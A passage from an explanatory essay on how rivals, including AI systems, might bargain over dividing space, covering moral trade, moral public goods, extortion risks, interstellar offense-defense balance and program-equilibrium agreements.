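With modest growth, A would take the risk even if it were more likely to fail than succeed. But if resources grow a thousandfold, half of the total already gives A most of what it could gain, so A would need to be almost certain of success to take the risk. Drexler adds that a war might destroy far more than the new resources, which makes trying to take everything even less attractive.

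The result depends on what happens to the loser. Going from half to 90 per cent is always worth about 0.26 to A, however large the total is. Growth makes A more cautious here only because A would miss out on it if it failed. If the loser instead kept a tenth of the new total, A would need about a 73 per cent chance of success, whether resources grew 1.5 times or 1,000 times. So the prospect of growth deters fighting most when a fight could prevent that growth.

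Drexler recognises that a logarithmic curve doesn't describe people exactly. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would probably be much keener to double that than to have $200 million instead of $100 million, although both doublings add the same utility on the curve. This helps his argument if rivals make one decision before the growth happens. It helps less if they decide repeatedly as they get richer, because a person used to $100 million might care a good deal about a second $100 million. He notes that a series of small decisions differs from one transformative choice.

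He also expects the desire for power over others to remain a problem. Growth cannot satisfy two rivals who each want to have more than the other. An equal split satisfies neither, and any other split satisfies only one. Their values are all-or-nothing, with a threshold just above half of the resources.

### What happens after everyone has enough?

A party may have some wants that are easy to satisfy and others that are not. A government might mainly want its people to be safe and comfortable, but also want to fill as much of space as possible with its culture. Once its people were safe and comfortable, the government would have only the second aim left and would bargain as a linear party.

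Suppose A and B each get 90 per cent of what they value from their first 1 per cent of the stars, and the remaining 10 per cent evenly from all the stars. They are equally likely to win a war that would destroy 1 per cent of the stars and leave the loser with none. War is then worth slightly less than half of the maximum to each, and each would do just as well with about 0.55 per cent of the stars by agreement. Both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than that to war, so the bargaining range covers almost the whole galaxy.

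Now suppose each side already has 1 per cent of the galaxy that no war could take from it. They are fighting only over the other 98 per cent, and each values those stars linearly. If a war would destroy 1 per cent of the contested stars, each side could expect to gain about 48.5 per cent of the galaxy from fighting and 49 per cent from an equal split. The range of splits that both sides would prefer to war is now less than 1 per cent of the galaxy wide.

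Wants that are easy to satisfy give a party reason to avoid war only while war would put them at risk. A guaranteed minimum protects the loser, but it also gives each side less to fear from war. Rivals would therefore do better to settle the whole division at once than to secure everyone's basic needs first and argue about the rest later.

### Whose values would control most of the stars?

People disagree about whether such linear wants would dominate a very rich future. Some argue that they would, because a person can use only so much food, living space or entertainment. Most resources would then eventually go to people and AI systems whose aims have no such limit, even if they were a small minority. If 99 per cent of people together needed only 1 per cent of the stars and sold or gave away the rest, the other 1 per cent of people could end up with nearly everything.

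Competition could have the same effect. Forethought expects its risk-averse systems to avoid risky investments so strongly that they could hardly grow their wealth. It counts this as a safety advantage because the systems couldn't gradually buy control of the economy. But systems more willing to take risks would then own a growing share of the economy, and later bargains over space would mostly be between parties that are hard to satisfy.

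The opposing argument starts from how people spend money now. People in rich countries have many times the income of their ancestors, yet American households give only a few per cent of their spending to charity. Personal wants seem to have grown with income. If this continued, most resources would go towards making individuals' lives longer, safer and more luxurious. Each improvement would probably matter less than the last, so people with such wants would have good reason to accept a split.

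The spending figures are weak evidence about the distant future, because the wealth of a whole galaxy is far beyond anything people have experienced. But the first argument also depends on people giving up resources they don't use, and they might keep them for security or status. Moral aims could be harder to satisfy than personal ones. MacAskill suggests that a world without today's obvious flaws and with plenty of everything we now want might still be far less valuable than the best future we could achieve. Someone who agreed might not be satisfied with comfort for everyone, although people with different moral aims might still find trades that suited both sides.

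The first division of space depends more on the values of the parties with the power to make it than on the values of people millions of years from now. They will probably be governments, companies and AI systems that still have a lot to lose, which favours an early agreement. They may have much less reason to compromise once each is safe and its easily satisfied wants are met.

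## Can moral trade settle what a border cannot?

A border lets each side do as it likes in its own territory, so it can't satisfy a party that cares what the other side does in its territory. Suppose A and B divide the stars between them, and B trains its digital workers by a method that makes them suffer. If A wants nobody anywhere to suffer, it will object to this method, but the border leaves B free to keep using it.

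In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a similar dispute. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if most habitats disappear. Each side has an even chance of building the first AGI and imposing its values everywhere. Victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, so each side expects 50 from the contest. But the ecologists may care more about large animals and rare species than about the number of insects. The two sides could agree to remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some of every species. If each side valued this deal at 60, both would prefer it to the contest, even though the contest destroys nothing.

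The gain comes from the two sides caring most about different animals. If both cared equally about every animal, removing 60 per cent of them would be worth 60 to the welfarists and 40 to the ecologists, which on average is no better than the contest.

Tomasik suggests that rivals settle such terms before the first spacecraft leave. Every craft could then carry the same compromise, so nobody would gain by grabbing extra territory. But the machines would have to keep to the terms for billions of years, which he thinks would be very hard to arrange.

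### How people trade over moral differences

Agreements like this are moral trades, exchanges that make the world better according to each participant's moral views, though those views differ. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she worries about animals. Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. She agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to the poor if he gives up meat. Paul doesn't think animals matter, but he thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth changing his diet. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. Letting each of them eat as they pleased would not have satisfied her, because she cares what Paul eats.

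People can trade even when they disagree completely about an issue. In Ord's other example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The donations would cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead. This can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each would see the two campaign donations together as worth a net $500 to their own cause, and would prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar given to their own campaign.

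Ord also counts trades in which one party gains only money, as when Victoria pays a stranger to stop eating meat. Both parties must prefer the deal to what would happen without it. If no single option achieves this, they can take turns, draw lots or add a side payment. Neither can agree to do something it believes it must never do. But strict rules can also help, because a party that never breaks promises is easier to trust. Under most forms of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, a party should break an unenforceable deal if its reputation would not suffer.

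The trade requires two kinds of trust. Victoria has to know that Paul has stopped eating meat, and Paul has to know that she is giving the money. They can show receipts, or each put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat. Victoria also has to believe that Paul would not have given up meat anyway. Ord calls this counterfactual trust, and thinks contract law cannot help provide it. It is easiest to establish over short periods and between friends who report their intentions honestly. Rival AI systems dividing the galaxy are unlikely to meet those conditions.

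Few markets for such trades have existed. Before the American elections of 2000 and 2004, websites let thousands of voters in different states offer to swap votes. In 2012, Repledge.com planned to match donations to the Republicans against donations to the Democrats and send the money to charity. It closed before making any trades, and Ord presumes unresolved legal questions were the reason.

### One galaxy for two sets of values

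Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, applies moral trade to the far future. Suppose most people want a pleasant version of ordinary human life, while a small minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. The minority could get this deal with little power, much as a rich collector could buy most of the world's Julius Caesar coins from people who care less about them. Groups might also trade because some prefer nearby stars, want resources sooner, or are more willing to gamble on galaxies that aliens may already occupy.

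This deal still draws a border, and it works only if neither group minds what the other does on its own side. If they care about what happens everywhere, they need what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a hybrid good, something both sides can accept in the same place. If one side cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they might fill the stars with beings who are both blissful and wise.

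Parties that value every star equally have a very narrow bargaining range when war would destroy only 1 per cent of the stars, but a good hybrid society would widen it greatly. If each party thinks the hybrid is 80 per cent as good as its own ideal, filling the whole galaxy with it gives each party 80 per cent of the value it places on having the galaxy to itself, compared with 50 per cent from an equal split.

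A hybrid has to be more than half as good as the ideal on both views to beat an equal split. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that parties with linear values will often find one, because the best use of resources on each view is probably very specific. In a footnote to *Convergence and Compromise*, they cite their earlier argument that the vast majority of experiences produce less than half as much value per unit of resources as the best ones. If that is right, most hybrids would fall below that threshold on at least one view.

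Similar values can make moral trade harder. In one example, Annie and Bob both think worship matters most but disagree about which god to worship, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie can probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with Bob, because nobody can worship both gods at once.

### Something everyone wants a little

Parties with linear values may still gain a great deal from moral trade if they also share a weaker preference. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with simulated copies of themselves or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. They value their own copies a thousand times as much as the shared good, and other people's copies hardly at all.

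If they act separately, each person makes copies of themselves and gets a value of 1. If they all produce the shared good instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, for a total of 1,000. Everyone is a thousand times better off by their own standards. In general, if *N* people each value their private good *R* times as much as the shared one, pooling multiplies the value each person gets by *N*/*R*, so they gain only when *N* is larger than *R*.

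Forethought calls the shared good a moral public good because everyone who values it benefits when it exists, no matter who pays for it. In a second example, either one ruler gets $100 trillion or 10 billion people split it equally. Each person wants some comforts, but values additional comforts less as they get more. Each also values a dollar spent on their own copies 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

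| Who decides | Comforts | Copies of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When people decide together, each dollar a person gives brings $10 billion to the shared good, and that person values the $10 billion twice as much as a dollar spent on copies.

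This is compatible with Moorhouse and MacAskill's doubt, which concerns parties trading over things that only one of them values. Two AI systems acting only for themselves would also gain little from pooling. If each owned half the stars, pooling would help only if each valued the shared good more than half as much as its own favourite, and it could at most double what they got. The gain could be much larger if each system acted for millions of people. If both populations spent everything on the same good, it would hardly matter who owned which stars, so they would have little to fight over.

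But each person does best by holding back while everyone else contributes. In the first example, someone who kept their galaxy for copies while all the others contributed would get about 1,001 instead of 1,000. Forethought considers a contract that takes effect only if enough people sign. A single refusal blocks the contract if it requires every signature, but if it requires only 90 per cent, people may hope to be among the other 10 per cent. With 1,000 people who value the shared good 1 per cent as much as their own, Forethought calculates that such a contract would succeed about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value it 0.001 per cent as much, it would almost always fail, even though each signer would pay $1 for a benefit worth $900.

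Advanced technology could make this worse, because people who expected such a contract might alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good. Nobody would then ask them to pay, and they would still benefit by their original values. Forethought therefore prefers to spread power widely but have a government collect taxes for the shared good. Rivals like A and B would first have to agree on who controlled that government.

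The argument also fails if people have no values in common, or if they spend a fixed share of their wealth on moral aims whatever the price. Forethought thinks people today do spend this way, since they rarely give much more after learning that charities are more effective than they thought. Smaller groups may also pool their resources for something only they want. For example, a nationalist who values the nation's benefit a hundred times as much as the shared good would rather pool resources with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people worldwide. Something many people want, such as very harsh punishment of wrongdoers, may also be bad.

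### What would it cost to stop a practice everywhere?

Ending B's painful training method would be a moral public good for everyone who objects to it. Suppose, for simplicity, that only A objects, and that each star where B uses the method reduces A's payoff by a quarter of what A gains from a star of its own. If the border splits the stars 60 to 40 in A's favor, A's payoff is 60 − 10 = 50 and B's is 40. Without the method, B's payoff would be 36.

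A could offer B more stars in return for a ban on the method throughout B's territory. B would need about 4.5 per cent more of the galaxy, because 44.5 per cent without the method is worth as much to it as 40 per cent with it. A would give up as much as 10 per cent. If they agreed on 7, both would gain. A would have 53 per cent, and B would have 47 per cent without the method, which is worth as much to it as about 42 per cent with it.

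A trade for a full ban fails if B depends heavily on the method. If B's stars lost three tenths of their value to B without it, B would want another 17 per cent of the galaxy in return, and A would refuse. They might still agree on a partial ban. Suppose four fifths of the suffering came from uses that gave B only a twentieth of the value of its stars. B would stop those uses in return for about 2 per cent of the galaxy, and A would be willing to give up more than 7 per cent. Tomasik describes a compromise of this sort, in which a robotics company may use a painful algorithm only after showing an ethics committee a clear need. A partial ban does not help a party that finds even one remaining case intolerable. If a party wants the stars only so that it can use the method, no share of the galaxy would compensate it for a ban.

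A ban can also help prevent a war. The table shows which shares of the stars for A would make both sides prefer a border to war. As before, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, war would destroy a fifth of the stars, and B would use the method everywhere if it won. Giving up the method would make B's stars worth a tenth less to it.

| Cost to A of each star where B uses the method | B keeps the method | B gives it up |
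|---|---|---|
| None | 48% to 68% | 48% to 64% |
| A quarter of a star | 52% to 68% | 40% to 64% |
| Two stars | 61% to 68% | 0% to 64% |

The more A hates the method, the harder it is to find a border that both accept while the method continues. At two stars, A would rather fight than accept a 60 to 40 split, partly because a war would destroy some of the stars that B could use. If the method were banned, they could agree on almost any border that left B enough to live on. So when one side strongly objects to what the other does, they have a reason to negotiate over the practice and the territory together.

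If A could ban the method by outvoting B, it would not have to compensate B, even if B lost 12 from the ban and A gained only 10. Moorhouse and MacAskill count such majority bans among the main obstacles to moral trade. They compare these bans to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which forbid something that a minority values highly and that they think arguably does little social harm.

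### Paying people to stop can invite threats

So far B has used the method for its own reasons. But if A will give up 7 per cent of the galaxy to end its use, B has a reason to adopt the method even if it is otherwise useless. Ord recognises this danger and gives the example of someone who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He doubts this could make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers that they believed made things worse. That is less reassuring if B can first announce that it will start using the method unless A gives up part of the galaxy.

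Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without her. In a summary of the essay, MacAskill warns that groups might rewrite their own values, or bind themselves, so that they would produce things others find terrible unless paid. He and Moorhouse worry more about threats to do harm than threats to withhold something good, because a threatener can usually get more leverage from harm with the same resources.

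A threat that works does not have to be carried out, but some victims will refuse, and some threateners will have committed to act if they do. Suppose executed threats use 1 per cent of all resources to produce the worst things possible. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future loses 2 per cent of its value, half from the good those resources could have done and half from the harm. If bad things count a hundred times as much, the harm equals 100 per cent of the value the future could have had, while the good reaches only 99 per cent, so the future is worse than nothing. Bad things might outweigh good ones because of a party's moral views or because they take fewer resources to produce.

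Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people with the best values may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing to do so. Pooling resources may add to the danger. Forethought notes that coordination might make it easier to threaten a whole group with something they all dislike, though it does not expect this to outweigh the benefits for most members.

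Laws against blackmail offer some protection, but existing ones do not rule out all such threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it may be very hard to draw an objective line between extortion and honest trade, and are unsure whether all sides would accept and keep a legal system that reliably prevented such threats. The difficulty is much the same as with counterfactual trust. If B offers to stop a practice in return for payment, the offer is honest if B would otherwise have continued for its own reasons, but it is extortion if B started in order to be paid. A could agree to pay B to stop only those practices it had used before a certain date, but B could start early if it expected the rule.

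*Convergence and Compromise* also cites Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018), which proposes that developers give an AI system an extra goal, such as preventing anyone from making a certain harmless object. The system would care about this goal as much as it cares about preventing suffering. A threatener could then gain just as much by threatening to make the object, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. This would work only if the threatener believed the new goal was real, and the system could still lose resources to extortion.

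## Could each side defend its share of space?

Rivals who have divided the stars will keep to the division only if neither would gain by taking the other's part later. In a defence-dominant setting, where holding territory requires far fewer resources than taking it, a border could last without a higher authority to enforce it. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that war between galaxies would be defence-dominant. His argument is weaker for neighbouring stars and weakest inside the solar system, where rivals would probably make their first division.

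### When guarding a border costs more than a war

The costly-lottery model counts what a war destroys but assumes that keeping the peace takes no resources. Rivals who distrust each other have to keep arming for as long as the border lasts. Coe's *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012) includes an essay, "Costly Peace," on how peace can leave both sides worse off than war.

Suppose, in the running example where war would destroy a fifth of the prize, A and B have split it 60 to 40. If each spends a tenth of its share on defence, A keeps 54 and B keeps 36, still more than the 48 and 32 they could expect from fighting. If each has to spend a quarter, A keeps 45 and B keeps 30, so both would rather fight once, because the winner would never have to arm again.

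Powell gives a general condition for parties that care about the future almost as much as the present. Let *d* be the fraction of the prize that a war would destroy and *m* the fraction that the two sides together spend on guarding the peace. Let *g* be how much higher A's chance of winning is when A attacks than when B does. At least one side prefers war if

*d* < *m* + (1 − *d*)*g*

If attacking brings no advantage, *g* is zero and A and B can spend up to 20 between them before one of them prefers war. If attacking adds five percentage points to either side's chances, *g* is 0.1 and the limit falls to 12. They could avoid this spending by disarming together, but neither could trust the other to stay disarmed, so Powell counts this as a commitment problem. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the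 United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship.

Rivals in space would find this condition hard to meet. In the example where A and B bargain over the Milky Way, a war would destroy only 1 per cent of the stars. If attackers and defenders had equal chances, guarding the border would therefore have to use less than 1 per cent of the galaxy's resources.

Strong defences relax this limit by making attacks fail. Suppose each side holds half the galaxy, an attack succeeds one time in ten, and a failed attacker loses its own half. An attack then yields about 10 per cent of the galaxy on average, so each side would prefer peace even if it used three quarters of its share for defence.

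Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, find that states do worst when neither attack nor defence has a large advantage. When defence has a large advantage, a small army is enough to deter an attack. When the two are closely matched, extra weapons make the most difference to who wins, so states buy more of them and fight longer wars. When attack has a large advantage, wars are likely but short. A short war can leave states better off on average than an expensive peace, though in the model it also eliminates one of them. Bressler and colleagues add that governments have often overestimated how well an attack would go, as Germany did when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

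### Lasers between galaxies

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge (2025) imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which is 2.5 million light years away. The two sides are about equally strong, and each uses the energy of every star in its galaxy. Rob Wiblin retold the argument in a 2026 video for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. His version assumes that both sides have already invented everything useful and that nothing travels faster than light.

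A laser gives no warning, because no signal can arrive before the beam does. Wiblin imagines an attacker combining the light of many stars into a beam of 10³⁵ watts, the output of about 260 million suns. Blowing Earth apart takes roughly 10³² joules, so the beam would need about a thousandth of a second, not the few microseconds Wiblin gives.

That calculation assumes the whole beam hits Earth, but light spreads out as it travels. A mirror of width *D* sending light of wavelength *λ* over a distance *L* produces a spot with a radius of about

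1.22*λL*/*D*

To focus infrared light with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre on Earth, a mirror in Andromeda would have to be about 4.5 million kilometres wide, almost 12 times the distance from Earth to the Moon.

An unsigned review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, says that Millidge relies on mirrors about 1,000 kilometres wide and that these are far too small. They are too small, but the review's own minimum width, 100 billion kilometres, is more than 20,000 times what a target the size of Earth requires. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) goes further and concludes that lasers do not work between galaxies. It calculates that the beam from a mirror one kilometre wide would spread to a width of 3 light years. The formula gives a width of about 200 times the distance from Earth to the sun, roughly a thousandth of the paper's figure.

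Even with the sums corrected, lasers are dangerous to anything large that cannot move out of the way. The beam from a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide would spread so much that only about one part in 20 million would hit Earth. If the beam carried 10³⁵ watts, that fraction would still be enough to blow the planet apart in about six hours.

A Dyson sphere, a set of collectors surrounding a star to catch its light, would be much easier to hit. If it were as wide as Earth's orbit, the attacker could use any number of mirrors, each only 190 kilometres wide, and together they could light the whole structure about a billion times as strongly as the sun lights Earth. The review also objects that mirrors spread across a galaxy could not coordinate quickly enough in battle. But these mirrors would only need to point at the same star, and the attacker could set a timetable long in advance.

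Small moving targets are much safer. The attacker aims using light that is 2.5 million years old, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. If a habitat changes its speed by one metre per second just after that light leaves, it will be about 158 billion kilometres from its expected position when the beam arrives, ignoring gravity.

Millidge therefore recommends that a defender draw the hydrogen out of its stars and use it to fuel billions of habitats that change course at random. He writes that attacking them would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". According to the review, the habitats would give off as much waste heat as a Dyson sphere, but this heat would show the attacker only where they had been millions of years earlier.

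### Projectiles and invasion fleets

A projectile travelling at close to the speed of light can carry sensors and steer towards a habitat as it approaches, but light from the launch reaches the defender first. At 90 per cent of light speed, a projectile takes 2.78 million years to cross 2.5 million light years, so the defender could have about 278,000 years of warning (Wiblin gives 250,000).

| Projectile's speed, as a share of light speed | Warning if the defender sees the launch | Warning if the defender first sees it 1,000 light years away | Energy per kilogram, in megatons of TNT |
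|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 million years | 1,000 years | 3.3 |
| 90% | 278,000 years | 111 years | 28 |
| 99% | 25,000 years | 10 years | 131 |
| 99.9% | 2,500 years | 1 year | 459 |

The energy figures come from *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection*. Launching a projectile at 99.9 per cent of light speed instead of 90 per cent takes about 16 times as much energy and cuts the defender's warning time by a factor of about 110, so an attacker with enough energy has good reason to use faster projectiles.

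A defender can deflect a projectile instead of destroying it, because space is so empty that a small sideways push will usually make it miss everything. Lasers could provide the push by burning material off the projectile's surface, and clouds of dust along likely routes could slow the projectile down and make it easier to see.

The unsigned review objects that deflection would take a lot of energy. Pushing a million-tonne projectile 100 kilometres off course in the last hour or so of its flight would take about 10²⁰ joules. But accelerating it to 90 per cent of light speed would take more than 10²⁶ joules, about a million times as much. A defender that started ten years earlier would have to change the projectile's sideways speed by less than a millimetre per second, rather than 25 metres per second. The projectile could use thrusters to steer back, so the defender would have to push it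 harder than they could correct. An attacker might also send more projectiles than the defender could handle at once.

An invasion fleet has to slow down when it arrives. Millidge, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), explains that the fleet must carry braking fuel, which the attacker must also accelerate at the start.

The amount of fuel a ship needs to stop depends on its engine. The best possible engine, which would turn all its fuel into light, would need 3.4 tonnes of fuel to stop each tonne of ship from 90 per cent of light speed. An engine whose exhaust travelled at a tenth of light speed would need about 2.5 million tonnes of fuel for each tonne of ship.

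The review suggests that a fleet could instead brake with a magnetic sail, which pushes against the thin gas between galaxies and needs no fuel, but it also says that the sail would give off visible radiation. Defenders would still see the fleet coming, and it would have to fight a whole galaxy's industry with no source of supplies. Wiblin thinks invasion might work late in a war, after lasers and projectiles had badly weakened the defender.

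Wiblin concludes that an attacker would almost certainly use up more resources than it could gain. An AI system that wanted as many paperclips as possible would make more of them by staying in its own galaxy. Such losses would do less to deter a party that wants to end some practice everywhere, because it may not care how many resources it uses up. Wiblin thinks such a party might get what it wanted with fewer resources through trade. A defender could also keep hidden weapons to strike back after a surprise attack, but these would deter only an attacker that wanted to survive.

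### What could defeat a strong defence?

The unsigned review agrees that defence probably has the advantage between galaxies but calls Millidge's argument circular because it assumes equal opponents. If A had settled a hundred galaxies and B only one, A could send a hundred times as many projectiles while using the same share of its resources. A could also have weapons that B had not yet invented. Distance would still help B, but an argument that assumes equal opponents does not show that B would survive.

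The most efficient ways of using a star may also be the easiest to attack. Wiblin concedes that moving habitats would probably be less efficient than Dyson spheres. If dispersal wasted 5 per cent of each side's resources, two sides with half the galaxy each would have 47.5 per cent left. If they fought a war that each had an even chance of winning, and that destroyed 1 per cent of the stars, each could expect 49.5 per cent on average, so both would prefer to fight. If dispersal reduced an attacker's chance of success to one in ten, neither would prefer to fight. However, a side that trusted its neighbour might build Dyson spheres to save the 5 per cent, which would give the neighbour a reason to attack.

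*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* describes self-replicating probes as the most effective weapon between galaxies. They could travel slowly, land on an asteroid and build copies of themselves, so the attacker would need to send little energy or material. If each probe made ten copies every 5,000 years, a million probes would become 10¹⁷ in about 55,000 years. At a tenth of light speed, they could reach Andromeda and destroy its civilisations in 27 to 35 million years. The defender would have to intercept every probe, because a single survivor could start replicating again.

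Probes might not work after such a long journey. Without continual repair, radiation would corrupt every part of a probe's memory several times over before it arrived. Copying errors would also build up. If 99.9 per cent of copies were perfect, only 37 per cent of probes would match the original after 1,000 generations. Probes that copied themselves without stopping to attack anything might come to outnumber the rest. But growing from a million probes to 10¹⁷ takes only 11 generations, after which about 99 per cent would still be exact copies.

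A probe that landed in an inhabited galaxy would also have to take materials that somebody was already using and watching. It would start building more machines from an asteroid, while the defenders could use the industry of billions of stars. The claim that one surviving probe is enough is therefore doubtful, unless a bombardment had already destroyed the defenders' sensors. Wiblin expects defenders to cope, but says their monitoring would have to be almost perfect even under heavy attack.

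Some weapons might ruin everyone's share. One possibility is vacuum decay, in which empty space would fall into a lower-energy state and the change would spread outwards at close to the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Nobody knows whether a civilisation could trigger this, or how much energy it would need. If one could, the only safe galaxies would be those so far away that the expansion of the universe kept the change from ever reaching them.

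A party that wanted resources might threaten to trigger vacuum decay but would gain nothing by doing so, whereas one that would rather see everything destroyed than leave it to a rival might carry out the threat. The danger would grow with the number of independent powers. If each of 1,000 colonies had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering vacuum decay in any given century, the chance that at least one would do so within 100,000 years would be about 63 per cent. The colonies would then need a common authority to police the weapon, because borders alone would not protect them.

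### Why nearby rivals are harder to hold off

The advantages of defence between galaxies come mainly from distance. The table repeats the earlier calculations for neighbouring stars and for two points in the solar system five times as far apart as Earth and the sun.

| | Between galaxies | Between neighbouring stars | Inside the solar system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 2.5 million light years | 4 light years | 42 light minutes |
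| Age of the attacker's information when its laser arrives | 5 million years | 8 years | 83 minutes |
| Distance a target moves in that time after changing its speed by 1 metre per second | 158 billion km | 250,000 km | 5 km |
| Mirror width needed to focus on Earth | 4.5 million km | 7 km | 14 cm |
| Warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed | 278,000 years | 5 months | Under 5 minutes |

A projectile could hardly reach that speed within the solar system, so the last figure is an extreme case. But a slower projectile could still destroy a city or a habitat.

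In *Colder wars*, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2009) argues that war between star systems would favour whoever struck first. He compares it to an early nuclear war, in which an attacker could strike from many directions at once, do enormous damage and give the victim too little warning to respond. An attacker could secretly enter the outskirts of another system and push a comet or asteroid towards an inhabited planet. Halley's comet would release about 20 million megatons if it hit at 30 kilometres a second. The defenders would have to watch the Kuiper Belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune with an estimated 70,000 objects more than 100 kilometres wide.

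Retaliation may not deter such an attack, because the victim might not know whom to blame. Nuclear fallout can help investigators identify the country that built a bomb, but a comet from the victim's own system would give them little evidence of who sent it. In one of Branwen's examples, system A steals a body from system B and throws it at system C. This is a serious objection to relying on retaliation when there are many colonies, but it matters less if there are only two powers, since each would know the other was responsible.

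*Colder Wars* also gives several reasons why the defender might win. Telescopes can spot spacecraft from far away, and a planet can have bigger lasers, thicker armour and oceans to absorb heat. But an attacker could bury lasers in an asteroid, and these would only have to hold off the defenders until impact. Branwen says it is not clear which side would have the advantage, but he assumes for the rest of his argument that the attacker would. He also assumes that most of the victims live on a planet. If they lived in millions of scattered habitats, one comet could kill only a few of them.

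Wiblin stresses that the case for strong defence applies to a mature civilisation that has prepared for war, while people today all live on one planet rather than in scattered habitats, and an enemy could predict that planet's orbit. Rivals within the solar system would also have almost no time to respond to an attack, and a factory that made solar collectors for one of them could switch to making lasers.

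Even around Earth, it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Satellites follow predictable orbits and have no cover, which helps an attacker. Inkstick's *With Starlink Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that networks of thousands of satellites are shifting the advantage to the defender. That supports Millidge's point about dispersal, but a network that can survive the loss of a few satellites might not survive an attack by an enemy with much greater industrial power.

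### Why strong defence encourages a land grab

Wiblin expects a "cosmic land grab" lasting a few million years to determine almost entirely how the universe is divided in the long term, because settlers keep what they take if nobody can dislodge them.

Strong defence makes it much more valuable to arrive first. Suppose A and B both want an empty galaxy worth 100, and A gets there before B. If B could fight on equal terms in a war that destroyed a fifth of the prize, it would get 40 on average, so A could keep at most 60 without a war. Arriving first would then be worth at most 20 more than arriving second. If B had no chance of dislodging A, A would get 100 and B nothing, so each would be willing to put far more resources into winning the race.

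Some of that spending would be wasted. A ship travelling at 99 per cent of light speed would reach Andromeda about 250,000 years sooner than one at 90 per cent, but would need nearly five times as much energy per kilogram. If both sides used the extra energy, neither would gain on the other.

The race would start in the solar system, where a short lead in AI development could become a large lead in industry and territory. In a comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader estimates that self-replicating factories could take Mercury apart for building material in about four years if they started at a million tonnes and doubled in size every month. The estimate ignores waste heat, which could slow the work a great deal. But at that rate of growth, a side that started two months before its rival would have four times as much industry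 and could end up with 80 per cent of the planet.

As in the race to AGI, a rival that expected to lose would have reason to attack before the leader was established. The stronger the leader's later defences would be, the stronger the reason to attack early. Strong defence could therefore make war between galaxies very unlikely but war on Earth or in the solar system more likely.

A and B could avoid both the race and the war by agreeing on a map that divided space before either launched any ships, much as Tomasik suggests for moral compromises. If the map gave A 60 per cent and B 40, and each side reached its own part, strong defences would protect both shares. But if A secretly sent ships to B's part first, the same defences would protect what A had stolen, and B might not find out for thousands of years.

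## Can AI systems bind themselves to a division or a draw?

Two rivals could divide space on a map or draw lots for a throne, but only if each could rely on the other to keep the agreement. Governments find this hard, partly because they can't look inside a rival government and see what it will do next year. AI systems might find it easier, because they could read each other's code, hand their power to a successor they build together, or let other AI systems enforce the terms.

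### Reading the other side's code

Open-source game theory studies players who act through programs that can read each other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes an early program of this kind, CliqueBot, which cooperates with an exact copy of itself and betrays every other program.

A similar program could make a draw binding in the running example, where A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of a prize worth 100:

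1. A and B write a program that concedes if its own side loses the draw, but goes to war at once if the other side is running anything different.
2. Each puts the program in charge of its forces and lets the other read it.
3. If the two copies match, the draw goes ahead at odds of 60 to 40.

If B installs a program that would fight after losing, A's copy detects the difference before the draw and starts a war. B can then expect 32 instead of 40. A would also do worse by cheating, getting 48 instead of 60, so neither needs an outside enforcer.

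Under exact matching, two programs that do the same thing would fail to cooperate if their code differed by a single comma. A later program, DupocBot, cooperates if it can find a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. The mathematician Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each must first prove what the other will do. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

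These methods have worked less well outside theory. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), a 2013 tournament let programs read each other's code, but analysing the code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. A later tournament let programs simulate their opponents instead, but two programs that simulate each other may never finish running.

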